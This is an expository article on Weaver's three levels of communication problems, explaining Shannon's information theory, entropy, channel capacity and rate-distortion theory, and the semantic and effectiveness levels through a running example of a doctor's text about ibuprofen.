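# Weaver's three levels of communication problems and the effectiveness level

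## Weaver's essay and the theory it explained

The American mathematician Warren Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels in his 1949 essay *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The first level concerns whether symbols arrive accurately, the second whether they convey what the sender meant, and the third whether the recipient acts on that meaning as the sender wished. The essay explained a theory by Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, to readers who could not follow the mathematics. Shannon's theory, which engineers now call information theory, deals only with the first level.

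Weaver labelled the levels A, B and C:

- At Level A, the technical problem is how accurately a system can transmit symbols.
- At Level B, the semantic problem is how closely what those symbols convey matches "the desired meaning".
- At Level C, the effectiveness problem is, in Weaver's words, "How effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?"

Suppose a doctor has just put a patient on a blood thinner and texts him, "Stop taking the ibuprofen." The message succeeds at the technical level if the letters on his screen match the ones she typed. It can still fail at the semantic level if he doesn't realise that the brand-name tablets in his cupboard are ibuprofen, or if he thinks she means him to finish the packet first. If he understands her but keeps taking the tablets because his knee hurts, the message fails only at the effectiveness level. Weaver wanted a "reasonably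 broad" definition of conduct, so it makes sense to count what the patient does and refrains from doing, including his later choices and what he tells other people.

### From a memorandum to a book

According to a book review in Inference, Shannon took a master's degree in electrical engineering at MIT in 1937 and a doctorate in mathematics there in 1940, then joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Much of his theory grew out of wartime work on codes. Kline (2004) writes in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* that large parts of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that made Shannon famous, came from a 1945 cryptography report. The paper appeared in two instalments in Bell's technical journal, where few people other than communications engineers and mathematicians were likely to see it.

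Weaver, who was not a communications specialist, had taught mathematics at the University of Wisconsin. From 1932 he directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, where he steered roughly ninety million dollars into experimental biology. In *Warren Weaver*, Rees (1987) quotes him as saying that he had a zest for exposition and a talent for organising but lacked the "strange and wonderful creative spark" of a good researcher.

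Weaver already knew Shannon, having awarded him a wartime contract for work on fire control (the aiming of guns). *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes the two men discussing the theory in the autumn of 1948. Weaver came away hoping, among other things, that it would help computers translate Soviet documents into English. He praised the work to Chester Barnard, the head of the Rockefeller Foundation, and sent him a layman's account of it early in 1949.

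While visiting the University of Illinois on foundation business, Weaver gave a copy of the account to Louis Ridenour, the dean of graduate studies, who passed it to Wilbur Schramm. Schramm ran the university's institute for communications research and oversaw the university's press. Both men had institutional reasons to want a book. Schramm wanted credibility for a new academic field, and Ridenour hoped the university would buy a computer.

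Weaver (1949) published a condensed version of the essay, *The Mathematics of Communication*, in *Scientific American* in July, before the book appeared. In it he presented the three levels, labelled the third "influential" and wrote of problems of "influence or effectiveness", so he used the two words almost as synonyms. An editor's note beside the article announced the book, Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), whose preface is dated September of that year.

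Linda Hall Library's *Warren Weaver* (2026) gives a different account, in which the university wanted to publish Shannon's paper, found it too hard for ordinary readers and asked Weaver for something simpler. The biography's order of events seems more likely, because Weaver still calls his text "this memorandum" in the printed essay. That is a more natural word for something he had written for the head of his foundation than for a commissioned book chapter.

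The book sold 6,000 copies in its first four years and more than 51,000 by 1990. The cover carried both names, and people began to speak of a "Shannon and Weaver" theory. Some even called Weaver its co-founder. He objected, telling Ridenour that his own contribution was "infinitesimal" beside Shannon's. He also thought his part should come first because it was an introduction. The 1949 edition seems to have put it last, since Kline cites it at pages 96 and 98, but by the 1964 printing it opened the volume.

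In an opening note to the essay, Weaver takes responsibility for the ideas and form of the first and third sections and describes the middle section as an interpretation of Shannon's papers. The three levels appear in the first section, so they are Weaver's, as is the claim there that any limitation discovered at Level A necessarily applies to Levels B and C. The diagram of a communication system and the measures of information are Shannon's, and he supported the measures with theorems. Weaver's levels are a tentative proposal for dividing up the subject, with no theorems to support them. He admits that the levels overlap and allows that one might end by finding the separation "artificial and undesirable".

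### Shannon's diagram

Shannon divided a communication system into five parts. The information source selects a message from a set of possible messages. The transmitter turns the message into a signal, which travels over the channel, the physical medium between the transmitter and the receiver. The receiver ordinarily reconstructs the message by reversing what the transmitter did. The destination is the person or thing the message is meant for.

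The doctor is the source of the text about ibuprofen, though her brain could also be called the source, as Weaver does for a speaker. Her phone is the transmitter, which converts letters into a radio signal. The phone network is the channel, the patient's phone is the receiver, and the patient is the destination.

Shannon's diagram also has a box for a noise source, which acts on the signal in transit. Noise is any unintended change to the signal, such as static on a radio or a wrong letter in a telegram. Some noise does little harm. A patient who reads "ibuprofin" will correct it without thinking, because English has far more structure than it needs to tell its words apart. Shannon called this surplus redundancy and estimated it at roughly half of ordinary written English.

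The last box in the drawing is the destination. The drawing does not show what follows, including whether the patient understands the text and whether he then leaves the tablets alone.

### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He considered it significant that the sender picks one message from a set, because an engineer has to build a system that can handle any of them. His measure of information therefore measures choice. As Weaver put it, information in this sense concerns what one could say more than what one does say.

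The unit of information is the bit, short for binary digit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely messages. The messages can be anything. In Weaver's example, one is the full text of the King James Bible and the other is the word "Yes". If the sender and recipient have agreed that 0 stands for the Bible and 1 for "Yes", the sender can indicate the choice with a single binary digit. The number of bits therefore does not indicate a message's length or importance. Weaver added that it is misleading, though convenient, to say that either message carries one bit, because the bit describes the whole situation of choosing between them.

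With more messages, all equally likely, the information is the base-2 logarithm of their number. A clinic that picks freely among 16 standard texts has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of choice. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the text, because each can halve the possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

Messages are seldom equally likely, and Shannon's general measure allows for that. He named it entropy, after the quantity in physics that has the same mathematical form. Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which message a source will produce. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

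H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If the clinic texts "continue" to nine patients in ten after a blood test and "stop" to the tenth, the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. That is less than half the entropy of an even split, because anyone who guesses "continue" will usually be right. If every patient got "continue", the entropy would be zero and there would be no need to send the texts.

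A figure such as 0.47 bits is an average over many messages, since nobody can send a fraction of a digit. Shannon gives an example in which a code's average length exactly equals the entropy. A source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The obvious code uses two binary digits for every letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses one digit for the most common letter and three for each of the two rarest, for an average of 1.75. No code that lets the recipient recover every letter can use fewer digits on average.

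Entropy describes the source alone. To find out how much information gets through a noisy channel, Shannon considered a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, over a line that flips one digit in a hundred. Subtracting the ten expected errors gives 990 bits per second, which overstates the rate. To show why, he imagined a line so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input. About half the digits would still match by chance, so subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second, although the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin.

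The recipient does not know which digits are wrong, so Shannon subtracted the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. After receiving a 0, the recipient can be 99 per cent sure that the sender sent a 0, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01), or about 0.081 bits per digit. Over a second that adds up to 81 bits, which leaves 919.

The quantity left after the subtraction is now called mutual information. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same whichever variable is known. Krippendorff (2009), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, stresses that it measures a relationship between sender and receiver, not a property of any message.

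Mutual information depends on the source as well as on the line. If the clinic sent its 90/10 results over the same line at 1,000 raw digits a second, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", the mutual information would be only about 413 bits per second, mostly because there was less uncertainty to remove. Channel capacity is the maximum mutual information over all possible sources. On this line, no source does better than an even split of 0s and 1s, so the capacity is 919 bits per second. A noiseless teletype line with 32 symbols of equal duration carries five bits per symbol, so at ten symbols a second its capacity is 50 bits per second.

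The maximum matters because of a theorem Shannon proved. As long as a source produces information no faster than the channel's capacity, some code will make errors as rare as one pleases. This is surprising because one would expect that removing nearly all errors on a noisy line would take more and more repetition, until the useful rate fell to zero. Above capacity, no code can make errors that rare. If a source produces 1,000 bits per second over the 919-bit line, the recipient is left with at least 81 bits per second of uncertainty, whatever code is used. Capacity is therefore the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with as few errors as one pleases. Getting close to it causes delay, since good codes work on long stretches of message at a time.

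### When the sender is a machine

None of these quantities depends on who or what is sending or receiving. Weaver defined communication as all the procedures by which one mind may affect another. But he noted that a broader definition might include machines, such as equipment that tracks an aeroplane and affects the course of a guided missile chasing it.

The patient could ask an AI system, instead of a doctor, about the ibuprofen. If the system can only answer, and cannot write a prescription or ring the pharmacy, it has influence only through what people do with its answers. Its influence is the difference between what happens given an answer and what would have happened under some stated baseline, such as no answer or the doctor's advice.

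Someone who wants to limit that influence could do so at any of Weaver's levels. A technical limit might restrict the system to two replies, "stop" and "continue", which caps each answer at one bit. A semantic limit would apply to what the patient takes the answer to mean. A limit at the effectiveness level would apply to how the answer changes what he does, including what he decides later and what he passes on to others. The technical limit is much the easiest to check, because it only requires counting the permitted replies. It might also be enough if Weaver was right that limitations at Level A carry over to Level C, but a one-bit answer can still tell a patient to stop taking a drug. It remains unclear at which level people should limit the influence of a system that only answers questions.

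## Why Shannon's theory covers only the technical level

On the first page of his 1948 paper, Shannon wrote that messages often refer to physical or conceptual things, but that these semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The system has to work for every message the sender might select, because its designers don't know which one it will be. Shannon did not mention a message's effect on its recipient, but his reason for leaving out meaning also applies to effect.

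### Building the system before anyone picks a message

Engineers built the phone network long before the doctor texted "Stop taking the ibuprofen", so they could not design it around that message. For all they knew, she would send "See you on Thursday". At best they could know which messages people might send and how often people send each kind. The network therefore needs a different signal for every possible message, and it will run faster on average if the common messages get the short signals. Telegraphers already did this by using a single dot for E and longer sequences for Q, X and Z. Once every possible message has a signal, the equipment can send whichever one she picks, regardless of what it means.

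Shannon gave the extreme case of a machine that calculates the digits of π. It can produce only one sequence, so its entropy is zero, and no channel is needed because a second machine at the receiving end could calculate the same digits. If that is impractical, the engineer can ignore what she knows about π, treat the digits as random and build a channel that could carry any digits. In both cases, the capacity she needs depends on what her design assumes the source could send.

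Someone designing a hospital messaging system knows something about meaning in advance, such as that "go to hospital now" matters more than "no change". Suppose the system has four standard texts, and "no change" goes to half the patients while "go to hospital now" goes to one in eight. Shannon's efficient code for those frequencies uses one binary digit for "no change" and three for "go to hospital now", purely because the second is rarer. Weaver accepted this, writing that a system that cannot handle everything perfectly should do its most likely jobs well, even if it is less efficient at the rare ones. A designer who wants to give urgent messages extra protection has to weight errors by their consequences. Shannon's basic coding theorems don't include such weights, although his work on approximate transmission does.

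### The Bible, "Yes" and swapped messages

Weaver illustrates the gap between information and content with a one-bit choice between the King James Bible and "Yes". The entropy formula depends only on the probabilities of the two messages, not on their length, their meaning or their possible effect on a reader's behavior.

One binary digit can stand for the whole Bible only if the recipient or his equipment already has the text. The digit tells him which of two messages to take, and does not encode the Bible's more than three million letters. The greeting telegrams of the 1940s worked in much the same way, since, as Shannon noted, a fairly short sequence of numbers could stand for a whole sentence or two. If the recipient had no Bible and the sender could choose any book, sending the same text would take millions of digits.

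The number of bits can also change while the meaning stays the same. Choosing "Yes" from 16 equally likely replies involves four bits, but choosing it from two equally likely messages, "Yes" and the text of the Bible, involves one. "Yes" could be the answer to the same question in both cases.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages, not on their content. When a clinic texts "continue" to nine patients in ten and "stop" to the tenth, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. Swapping the words, so that nine patients in ten get "stop", leaves the entropy unchanged. But if the patients do as they are told, the share who stop taking their tablets rises from 10 per cent to 90.

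A formula based on entropy alone therefore couldn't measure the effect on conduct, because it would have the same value for both clinics, whose entropy is the same. Mutual information and channel capacity can't measure this effect either, because renaming the messages one for one doesn't change the rate of transmission, a point that Shannon called trivial.

The argument holds the probabilities fixed, though in real life they would probably change. People choose words for what they mean, so meaning affects how often each word appears. In Weaver's example, the next word after "in the event" is quite likely to be "that" and very unlikely to be "elephant". Regularities like this lower the entropy of English, but they enter the theory only as frequencies, and a random process can reproduce many of them without using meaning. Shannon generated strings of words by chance, making each word depend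 only on the one before. One way to do this is to pick a word from a book, open the book at another page, read until the word appears again and copy the word after it. His sample included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable as English.

Complete gibberish has even more entropy than ordinary prose, about twice as much. If a source picks with equal probability from 26 letters and a space, each symbol has log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Shannon estimated that English is roughly half redundant, which gives ordinary text about 2.4 bits per symbol. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who independently developed a similar measure, used the word "information" differently in a popular book of 1950. As Kline recounts, Wiener equated the amount of information with the "amount of meaning" and held that a purely haphazard pattern could convey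 no information, whereas in Shannon's sense such a pattern has the most. Wiener's usage is close to the everyday sense of the word.

### What Shannon gained by leaving meaning out

Because only the probabilities matter, one proof can cover every source with the same statistics. Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 texts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being "stop". There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of "stop" and "continue", but nearly all are improbable enough to ignore, because the number of "stop" texts will almost always be near 100. Shannon proved that for most purposes one can treat long sequences as if there were only 2 to the power of the entropy per text times the number of texts, all equally likely. In this example, that is about 2⁴⁶⁹ sequences.

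The sender can number the likely sequences and transmit only the number. That takes somewhat more than 469 binary digits instead of 1,000, and the excess per text shrinks as the sequences get longer. The unlikely sequences get longer labels, which hardly affect the average because those sequences are rare. In his proof, Shannon assigned numbers to the likely sequences in "an arbitrary one to one way", which he could do only because their contents play no part.

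The result is a theorem about noiseless channels. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a channel has a capacity of C bits per second, some code can transmit at a rate as close as one likes to C/H symbols per second, and no code can exceed that rate. For noisy channels, Shannon used a similar count of likely sequences and averaged the errors over a group of codes. If the average is tiny, at least one code in the group must do at least that well. This proves that a good code exists without showing how to build it.

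Shannon's proofs do not depend on meaning, so his theorems apply to people who understand a message differently and to machines communicating with each other. If the proofs had depended on meaning, he would have needed to know something about the people at each end. For example, a patient who doesn't realise that his brand-name tablets are ibuprofen gets a different meaning from the same message about the drug than a neighbour who does.

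In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) judged that Shannon had clarified the communication engineer's problem about as much as anyone could. He wrote that engineers before Shannon had neither formulated the problem successfully nor found a measure for what they were transmitting. Pierce was Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs and called himself a "Shannon worshiper", which is a reason to discount his praise somewhat. According to Kline, engineers were sceptical of the theory at first and did not apply it successfully to space and computer communications until the late 1960s.

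Shannon called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem, which does not imply that he thought it unimportant. Ralph Hartley, the Bell Labs researcher whose 1928 measure Shannon was extending, had also left meaning out. Weaver slightly misquoted Shannon's sentence, writing "engineering aspects" for "engineering problem", but he made the fair point that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning. His claim that technical limits bind the higher levels depends on that possibility, which Shannon's sentence leaves open.

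### Choosing what counts as an error

Shannon left room for the purpose of a message in one part of his theory. He described the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately", and anyone who accepts an approximation has to decide which errors matter. In the second instalment of the 1948 paper, he introduced a function that assigns each pair of sent and recovered messages a number for how undesirable that outcome is. He measured the quality of a system by the average of those numbers. For speech, the number might be the fraction of words that a listener gets wrong. His earlier theorems had tacitly used another such function, the count of wrong symbols.

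He developed the idea into what is now called rate-distortion theory. In *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959), Shannon starts from a table of non-negative numbers. The entry dᵢⱼ is the "distortion" when the source produces letter i and the receiver reproduces it as letter j. The average distortion, d, is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the probability of that pair. For each tolerable level of d, the source behaves, for coding purposes, like one with a rate of only R(d) bits per letter.

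If each wrong text from the clinic counts as 1, then d is the share of texts that are wrong. For d up to 0.1, R(d) for this source is the entropy of the texts minus the entropy of an error that occurs with probability d. A clinic that accepts no errors needs the full 0.47 bits per text. If it accepts one wrong text in 20, it needs 0.469 − 0.286, or about 0.18 bits. If it accepts one in ten, it needs no channel, because assuming "continue" for everybody is wrong for only one patient in ten.

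Now suppose a wrong "continue" can lead to a serious bleed, and the doctor counts it as 20 times as bad as a wrong "stop". Assuming "continue" for everybody now causes an average harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2 per patient, while assuming "stop" causes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the line is down, the better default is now "stop" instead of "continue", although the probabilities and the entropy have not changed. A clinic that accepts no harm still needs 0.47 bits, because any error causes some harm. The hospital designer can use the same kind of table to give her urgent messages more weight.

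The theory can include the loss from a wrong action, and engineers have since designed systems around such losses. But the doctor chose the number 20. The patient with the bad knee might choose 5, and the mathematics would work just as well. Weaver had said that the effectiveness problem involves the value judgements needed to give "success" and "desired" a useful meaning. In rate-distortion theory, whoever fills in the table makes those judgements, and the theory takes them as inputs.

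The entries in the table also depend on how patients respond to the texts. A loss of 20 for a wrong "continue" makes sense only if patients who read "continue" keep taking their tablets. If half of them ignore their texts, the doctor has to find that out and recalculate the average loss for each entry. Shannon's theorems give the rate needed for a stated loss, but they cannot provide the facts about how people respond.

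### Weaver's hope and Shannon's warning

Weaver expected the theory to apply well beyond the technical level. He compared it to a discreet girl at a telegraph counter, who ignores what the telegrams mean but must be ready for any that come to her desk. He thought language also had to serve everything people might want to say, and so should be studied statistically. He thought extending Shannon's diagram to the semantic and effectiveness levels would probably take only "minor additions, and no real revision". In his view, the analysis had clarified the subject so well that people were perhaps ready for the first time for "a real theory of meaning".

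Weaver suggested that a general theory would have to include the capacity of the audience as well as that of the channel, and he remarked of the shared term "capacity" that "even the words are right!" Trying to send more than a channel's capacity causes unavoidable error. Weaver thought it probably true, "by direct analogy", that overloading an audience would cause general confusion rather than waste only the excess.

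Shannon came to distrust attempts to extend information theory to other fields. In *The Bandwagon* (1956), a one-page editorial in the journal of the information theorists' professional group, he complained that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Researchers were by then applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics, physics, economics and the theory of organisation. He told them that its basic results had a very specific focus that was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He described the core of the subject as a branch of mathematics, "a strictly deductive system".

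Shannon believed that many concepts from information theory would prove useful in other fields, and he thought some results were already promising. But establishing such applications was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". It would take hypotheses and slow experimental work. Shannon wrote that if a human being acts in some situations like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact and has to be tested under many conditions. By this standard, Weaver's idea about audiences is a hypothesis. It may well be right, but the coding theorem is not evidence for it until someone shows that audiences behave like noisy channels in the relevant respects.

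Other information theorists shared his irritation. Kline describes Robert Fano of MIT as "leading a private fight" against unjustified uses of the theory. In 1958 Peter Elias, also at MIT, published an editorial making fun of a generic paper called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion" and suggested that people stop writing such papers. Pierce worried that people would dismiss the theory because of its misuses. In *Claude E. Shannon*, Noll quotes the book he and Pierce wrote in 1990: "Information theory is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it."

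Kline holds Weaver partly responsible for the confusion. Many of the researchers who read the theory semantically relied on Weaver's remark that the theory of the technical level was, to a significant degree, also a theory of the other two levels. In 1973, for example, Jack Belzer, an information scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, had seventy users predict the relevance of documents from their citations, abstracts or opening and closing paragraphs. He put the resulting probabilities into entropy equations and concluded that he had measured the "amount of meaningful information" in the full documents. Kline finds this dubious. By the swapping argument, two documents that gave opposite advice would get the same score if users predicted their relevance equally well.

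Results in information science mostly support Shannon's view. By 1981, Pranas Zunde, who had used Shannon's equations to design library indexes, conceded that the enthusiasts' claims had not yet been justified, and he blamed the semantic applications. One successful use was at the technical level, where a data compression method from the 1970s became the basis for some of the compression in personal computers.

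## Understanding a message and acting on it

Weaver defined the semantic and effectiveness levels in about two pages of prose, without formulas, so what counts as a failure at either level depends on how one interprets his definitions.

### Agreeing on what a message means

At the semantic level, Weaver compares the meaning the sender intended with the meaning the receiver takes from the message. The second should be identical to the first, or a "satisfactorily close approximation" of it. Suppose a doctor texts a patient "Stop taking the ibuprofen", meaning that he should take no more of it while he is on a blood thinner. If he understands roughly that, she has succeeded at this level, even if he doesn't know how the two drugs interact.

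This definition does not depend on whether the message is true. The doctor's text could convey exactly what she meant even if she were mistaken about ibuprofen or lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes Weaver's semantic problems as relating to "meaning and truth", which is broader than what he wrote.

People can never be quite certain that their meanings match. Weaver imagines a Mr Y who suspects that a Mr X does not understand him. If Mr Y can only keep talking, then in theory he cannot settle the matter in any finite time. He can ask "Do you now understand me?" and Mr X can answer "Certainly, I do", but Mr X may not have understood that question either. Weaver illustrates the problem by putting the question in Polish and the answer in Japanese. Mr Y could ask another question to check the answer, but Mr X might misunderstand that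 one too.

The argument rules out certainty, but not good evidence. If the doctor asks "Do you understand?", the patient will probably say yes whatever he thinks. If she asks which packets he is going to put away, his answer will probably reveal any mistaken idea of what ibuprofen is.

Weaver thought explanations could reduce the difficulty to a tolerable size but never eliminate it. An explanation only approximates the idea behind it, but people can follow it because its words have already become reasonably clear "by operational means". He did not define that phrase, but he wrote "by usage" instead in his *Scientific American* article, so he seems to mean that people learn some words from what happens when others use them. His example is the word for "yes", which one can make clear quickly in any language. On this view, watching what the other person does is part of how people come to trust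 that they understand each other.

The problem also arises with pictures. Weaver asked readers to consider what an American newsreel would mean to a Russian. He did not answer, but in 1949 a viewer in Moscow might have taken a shot of a full shop window as propaganda, even if the people who filmed it saw it as ordinary life.

### A semantic receiver and semantic noise

Weaver suggested adding two boxes to Shannon's diagram to deal with meaning. One, the "semantic receiver", would sit between Shannon's receiver and the destination and decode the message a second time. It would match the statistical characteristics of the message's meaning to the "statistical semantic capacities" of the audience, which could be everyone who might receive the message or only the people the sender wants to affect.

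If most of a clinic's patients know their tablets by brand name, the brand name suits that audience better than the word "ibuprofen". Genosko, in *Regaining Weaver and Shannon*, points out that matching a message to its audience implies some sensitivity to small groups of receivers, although Weaver expressed the idea in statistical language. But such statistics describe a group, so a clinic might know that a third of its patients don't recognise "ibuprofen" without knowing whether a particular patient does.

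The other new box, "semantic noise", would sit between the information source and the transmitter. It stands for distortions of meaning that the source does not intend but that affect the destination. Weaver renamed Shannon's kind of noise "engineering noise" to distinguish the two. He thought a sender might adjust a message so that its meaning plus the semantic noise added up to the meaning she wanted. For example, a doctor who knows that some patients read "stop" as "stop when you have finished the packet" could instead write "take no more from tonight". The addition is figurative, since Weaver proposed no unit for either quantity.

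Weaver puts this box at the sender's end, and in the magazine version he even says that the information source, such as a speaker, introduces the distortion. This is odd, because the distortion comes from the combination of the wording and the reader, so no single place in the diagram is right for it. For example, nothing is wrong with the doctor's wording when a patient fails to realise that his brand-name tablets are ibuprofen.

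In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a better account of how such misunderstandings arise. They observed that one sentence can convey different information to two people for at least two reasons. The two people may interpret it as belonging to different languages or, more commonly, evaluate it against different evidence, as happens when the patient doesn't know the fact about his tablets.

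Carnap and Bar-Hillel also reported that people had tried to apply the term "semantic noise" to cases in which a message arrives intact but the receiver reacts differently from what the sender expected. That usage is too broad for the semantic level, because it includes a patient who understands the text and ignores it, even though nothing has distorted the meaning.

Engineers have since taken up both of Weaver's remedies. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022) uses the term "semantic encoding" for choosing a message to suit the way the receiver interprets it. The paper's example is writing prompts for large language models, where users have to adjust their wording because they cannot change how the model interprets it. In semantic decoding, the receiver tries to work out the meaning without accurate prior information about what the sender is likely to mean.

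### Semantics without senders and receivers

Shao and colleagues count Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory among the most notable attempts at a theory of semantic communication. The theory concerns meaning, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel said plainly that it does not deal with what Weaver called the semantic problem. They measured the information in a sentence and left out what the sender intended and what the receiver understood.

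In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory of semantic information, a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it excludes. They illustrated this with a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. There are four possibilities for each person, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete descriptions of the community. "The first person is female" is true in 32 of them, while "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in only four. One of their measures of information is log₂(1/p), where p is the sentence's logical probability, meaning the combined probability of the descriptions in which it is true. If all 64 descriptions are equally probable, the first sentence carries log₂(64/32) = 1 bit and the second carries log₂(64/4) = 4 bits.

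Carnap and Bar-Hillel distinguished the information in a sentence from the amount of it, a distinction that entropy does not capture. "The first person is male" and "The first person is female" each carry one bit, but they carry different information because they are not logically equivalent.

The theory covers only declarative sentences, so it doesn't directly apply to "Stop taking the ibuprofen". The doctor could send a statement instead, such as "Ibuprofen can make you bleed while you are on this blood thinner". How much that adds depends on what the patient already knows, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel allowed for this by defining the information in one sentence relative to another. But they illustrated the idea with an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and draws every logical conclusion from his evidence. This receiver would learn nothing from "17 × 19 = 323", which carries zero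 semantic information because it is true in every possible case, though they accepted that some real people might learn a good deal from it.

A real patient who had once read the ingredients on his packet might not realise that the doctor's warning applied to his own tablets, although an ideal patient would see this at once. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared their theory to the physics of ideal gases, which is useful although no actual gas is ideal. They hoped it would be a step towards a theory of what actual people learn from messages. Bar-Hillel and Carnap (1953) later presented the subject to readers of a philosophy journal in *Semantic Information*.

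They assigned any study that explicitly involves a sender and a receiver to "pragmatics". The American philosopher Charles Morris had already defined that term in *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (1938), part of an encyclopedia that he and Carnap helped to edit. Morris divided the study of signs into three parts. Syntactics covers how signs relate formally to one another, semantics covers how they relate to the objects they apply to, and pragmatics covers how they relate to the people or animals who interpret them.

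Morris's three parts match Weaver's three levels poorly. If noise turns "stop" into "shop", the text has failed at the technical level, whether or not "shop taking the ibuprofen" is grammatical. Semantics in Morris's sense relates the word "ibuprofen" to a drug, but Weaver's semantic level concerns whether two people take the word to mean the same thing, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel recognized as a matter for pragmatics.

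The effectiveness level belongs to pragmatics too. In the lecture slides *Semiotik = ???*, Withalm (2008) quotes a definition from Morris's 1946 book in which pragmatics covers the "origin, uses and effects of signs" within behaviour. This includes unwanted effects as well as a doctor's reasons for sending a text. Morris published both definitions before Weaver's essay, but Weaver does not mention him there, and the similarity between their threefold divisions is weak evidence that Weaver borrowed from Morris.

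Morris also tied meaning closely to conduct. In one of his examples, a traveller gets a letter from a friend about a region and prepares to deal with the region appropriately. For Morris, the letter is a sign to the traveller because it has this effect. Weaver's wording, by contrast, suggests that the recipient first gets the meaning and then acts on it.

### Reading the effectiveness question

Weaver's question for Level C is "How effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?" Several later researchers have tried to measure "how effectively", but that requires first defining the other terms in the question.

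In Weaver's Level C question, the meaning the recipient received causes their conduct, and that meaning may differ from the one the sender intended. Level C depends on Level B only to a limited extent, because the recipient has to take some meaning from the message, but not necessarily the intended one.

A strict reading of "received meaning" excludes any effect a message has by other means. If the buzz of the phone wakes the patient and he gets up and takes a tablet, the text has changed his conduct, but its meaning played no part. Yet Weaver says that effectiveness in speech involves everything from the "mere mechanics of style" to the emotional side of propaganda. A kind text may work better than a curt one with the same meaning. Weaver also counted music and ballet as communication, and it is hard to say what meaning a tune conveys. He probably wanted Level C to cover more than his question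 does.

Weaver expected readers to object that influencing conduct is too narrow a purpose to assign to all communication. A letter of condolence, for instance, is meant to comfort. He replied that with a reasonably broad definition of conduct, communication either affects conduct or has no discernible effect. A widow comforted by the letter may sleep better or ring a friend. If she never does anything differently because of it, nobody else can tell that it helped.

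The two versions of this sentence differ only in that the book has "discernible and probable effect" and Weaver's *Scientific American* article has "discernible and provable". One may be a misprint for the other. "Provable" makes better sense because the claim is then about evidence, and an effect that never shows in anything a person does would be very hard to prove.

With either word, the claim is nearly true by definition. If the patient's pulse jumps when he reads the text, the doctor could discern that effect by feeling his wrist. This would refute Weaver unless a pulse counts as conduct. A definition broad enough to protect the claim also makes Level C harder to measure, since nobody can record everything a person does and refrains from doing for the rest of his life. Measuring it therefore requires deciding which acts to count and for how long.

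Weaver does not say whose desires determine the "desired" conduct. The natural reading is that the sender's do, because he explains that "the desired meaning" in the Level B question is the meaning the sender intends, and he also speaks of "the audience one wishes to affect". But his remark about value judgements would be odd if only the sender's wishes mattered, because one could simply ask her what they were.

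The doctor wants the patient to avoid a bleed, and the patient wants to walk to the shop without pain. A text that makes him give up the tablets may achieve what she wants but not what he wants. A fraudster's email that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings is a complete success if judged by the fraudster's wishes. Genosko remarks that the effectiveness problem is not far from marketing, where success normally depends on what the sender wants. Morris was more worried about the receiver. In a passage that Withalm quotes, he warned that a person who is not alert becomes "a veritable robot manipulated by signs".

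Shao and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that the transmitter and receiver communicate to carry out a task together. That assumption fits two machines built for the same job, but not a salesman and his customer, or perhaps an AI adviser whose developer and user want different things. When people's goals conflict, it is simplest to define success by what the sender wanted and to judge separately whether that was a good thing to want.

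### Success, influence and the baseline

A message succeeds if the recipient does what the sender wanted. It has influence if the recipient does anything he would not have done under the baseline, whether or not the sender wanted it. Weaver's question combines the two, since the received meaning has to affect conduct in the desired way. But Weaver never specified a baseline to compare the recipient's conduct with.

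The measured effect of a message can change greatly depending on what it is compared with, even though its success rate stays the same. Suppose a clinic texts 100 patients to stop taking ibuprofen, and 80 stop. If 70 would have stopped without any text, because the pharmacy gave them a leaflet, the text added ten. If 90 would have stopped after a phone call from the doctor, ten fewer stopped with the text than would have with a call. If 15 would have stopped after a mistaken text saying "continue", the difference is 65.

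The right choice among these baselines depends on the purpose. A clinic deciding whether texts are worth sending should compare them with no text. If it is considering replacing phone calls with texts, it should compare them with calls. Someone who wants to know how much damage a wrong message could do should use the mistaken text as the baseline.

Silence can carry a message, so sending nothing is not always a neutral choice. Suppose the clinic has told patients that it will text only those with a problem. A patient who hears nothing will conclude that all is well and keep taking his tablets. If the clinic then compares patients it texted with those it didn't, it is comparing the effects of two messages. Measuring the effect of no message would require patients who were not expecting to hear either way.

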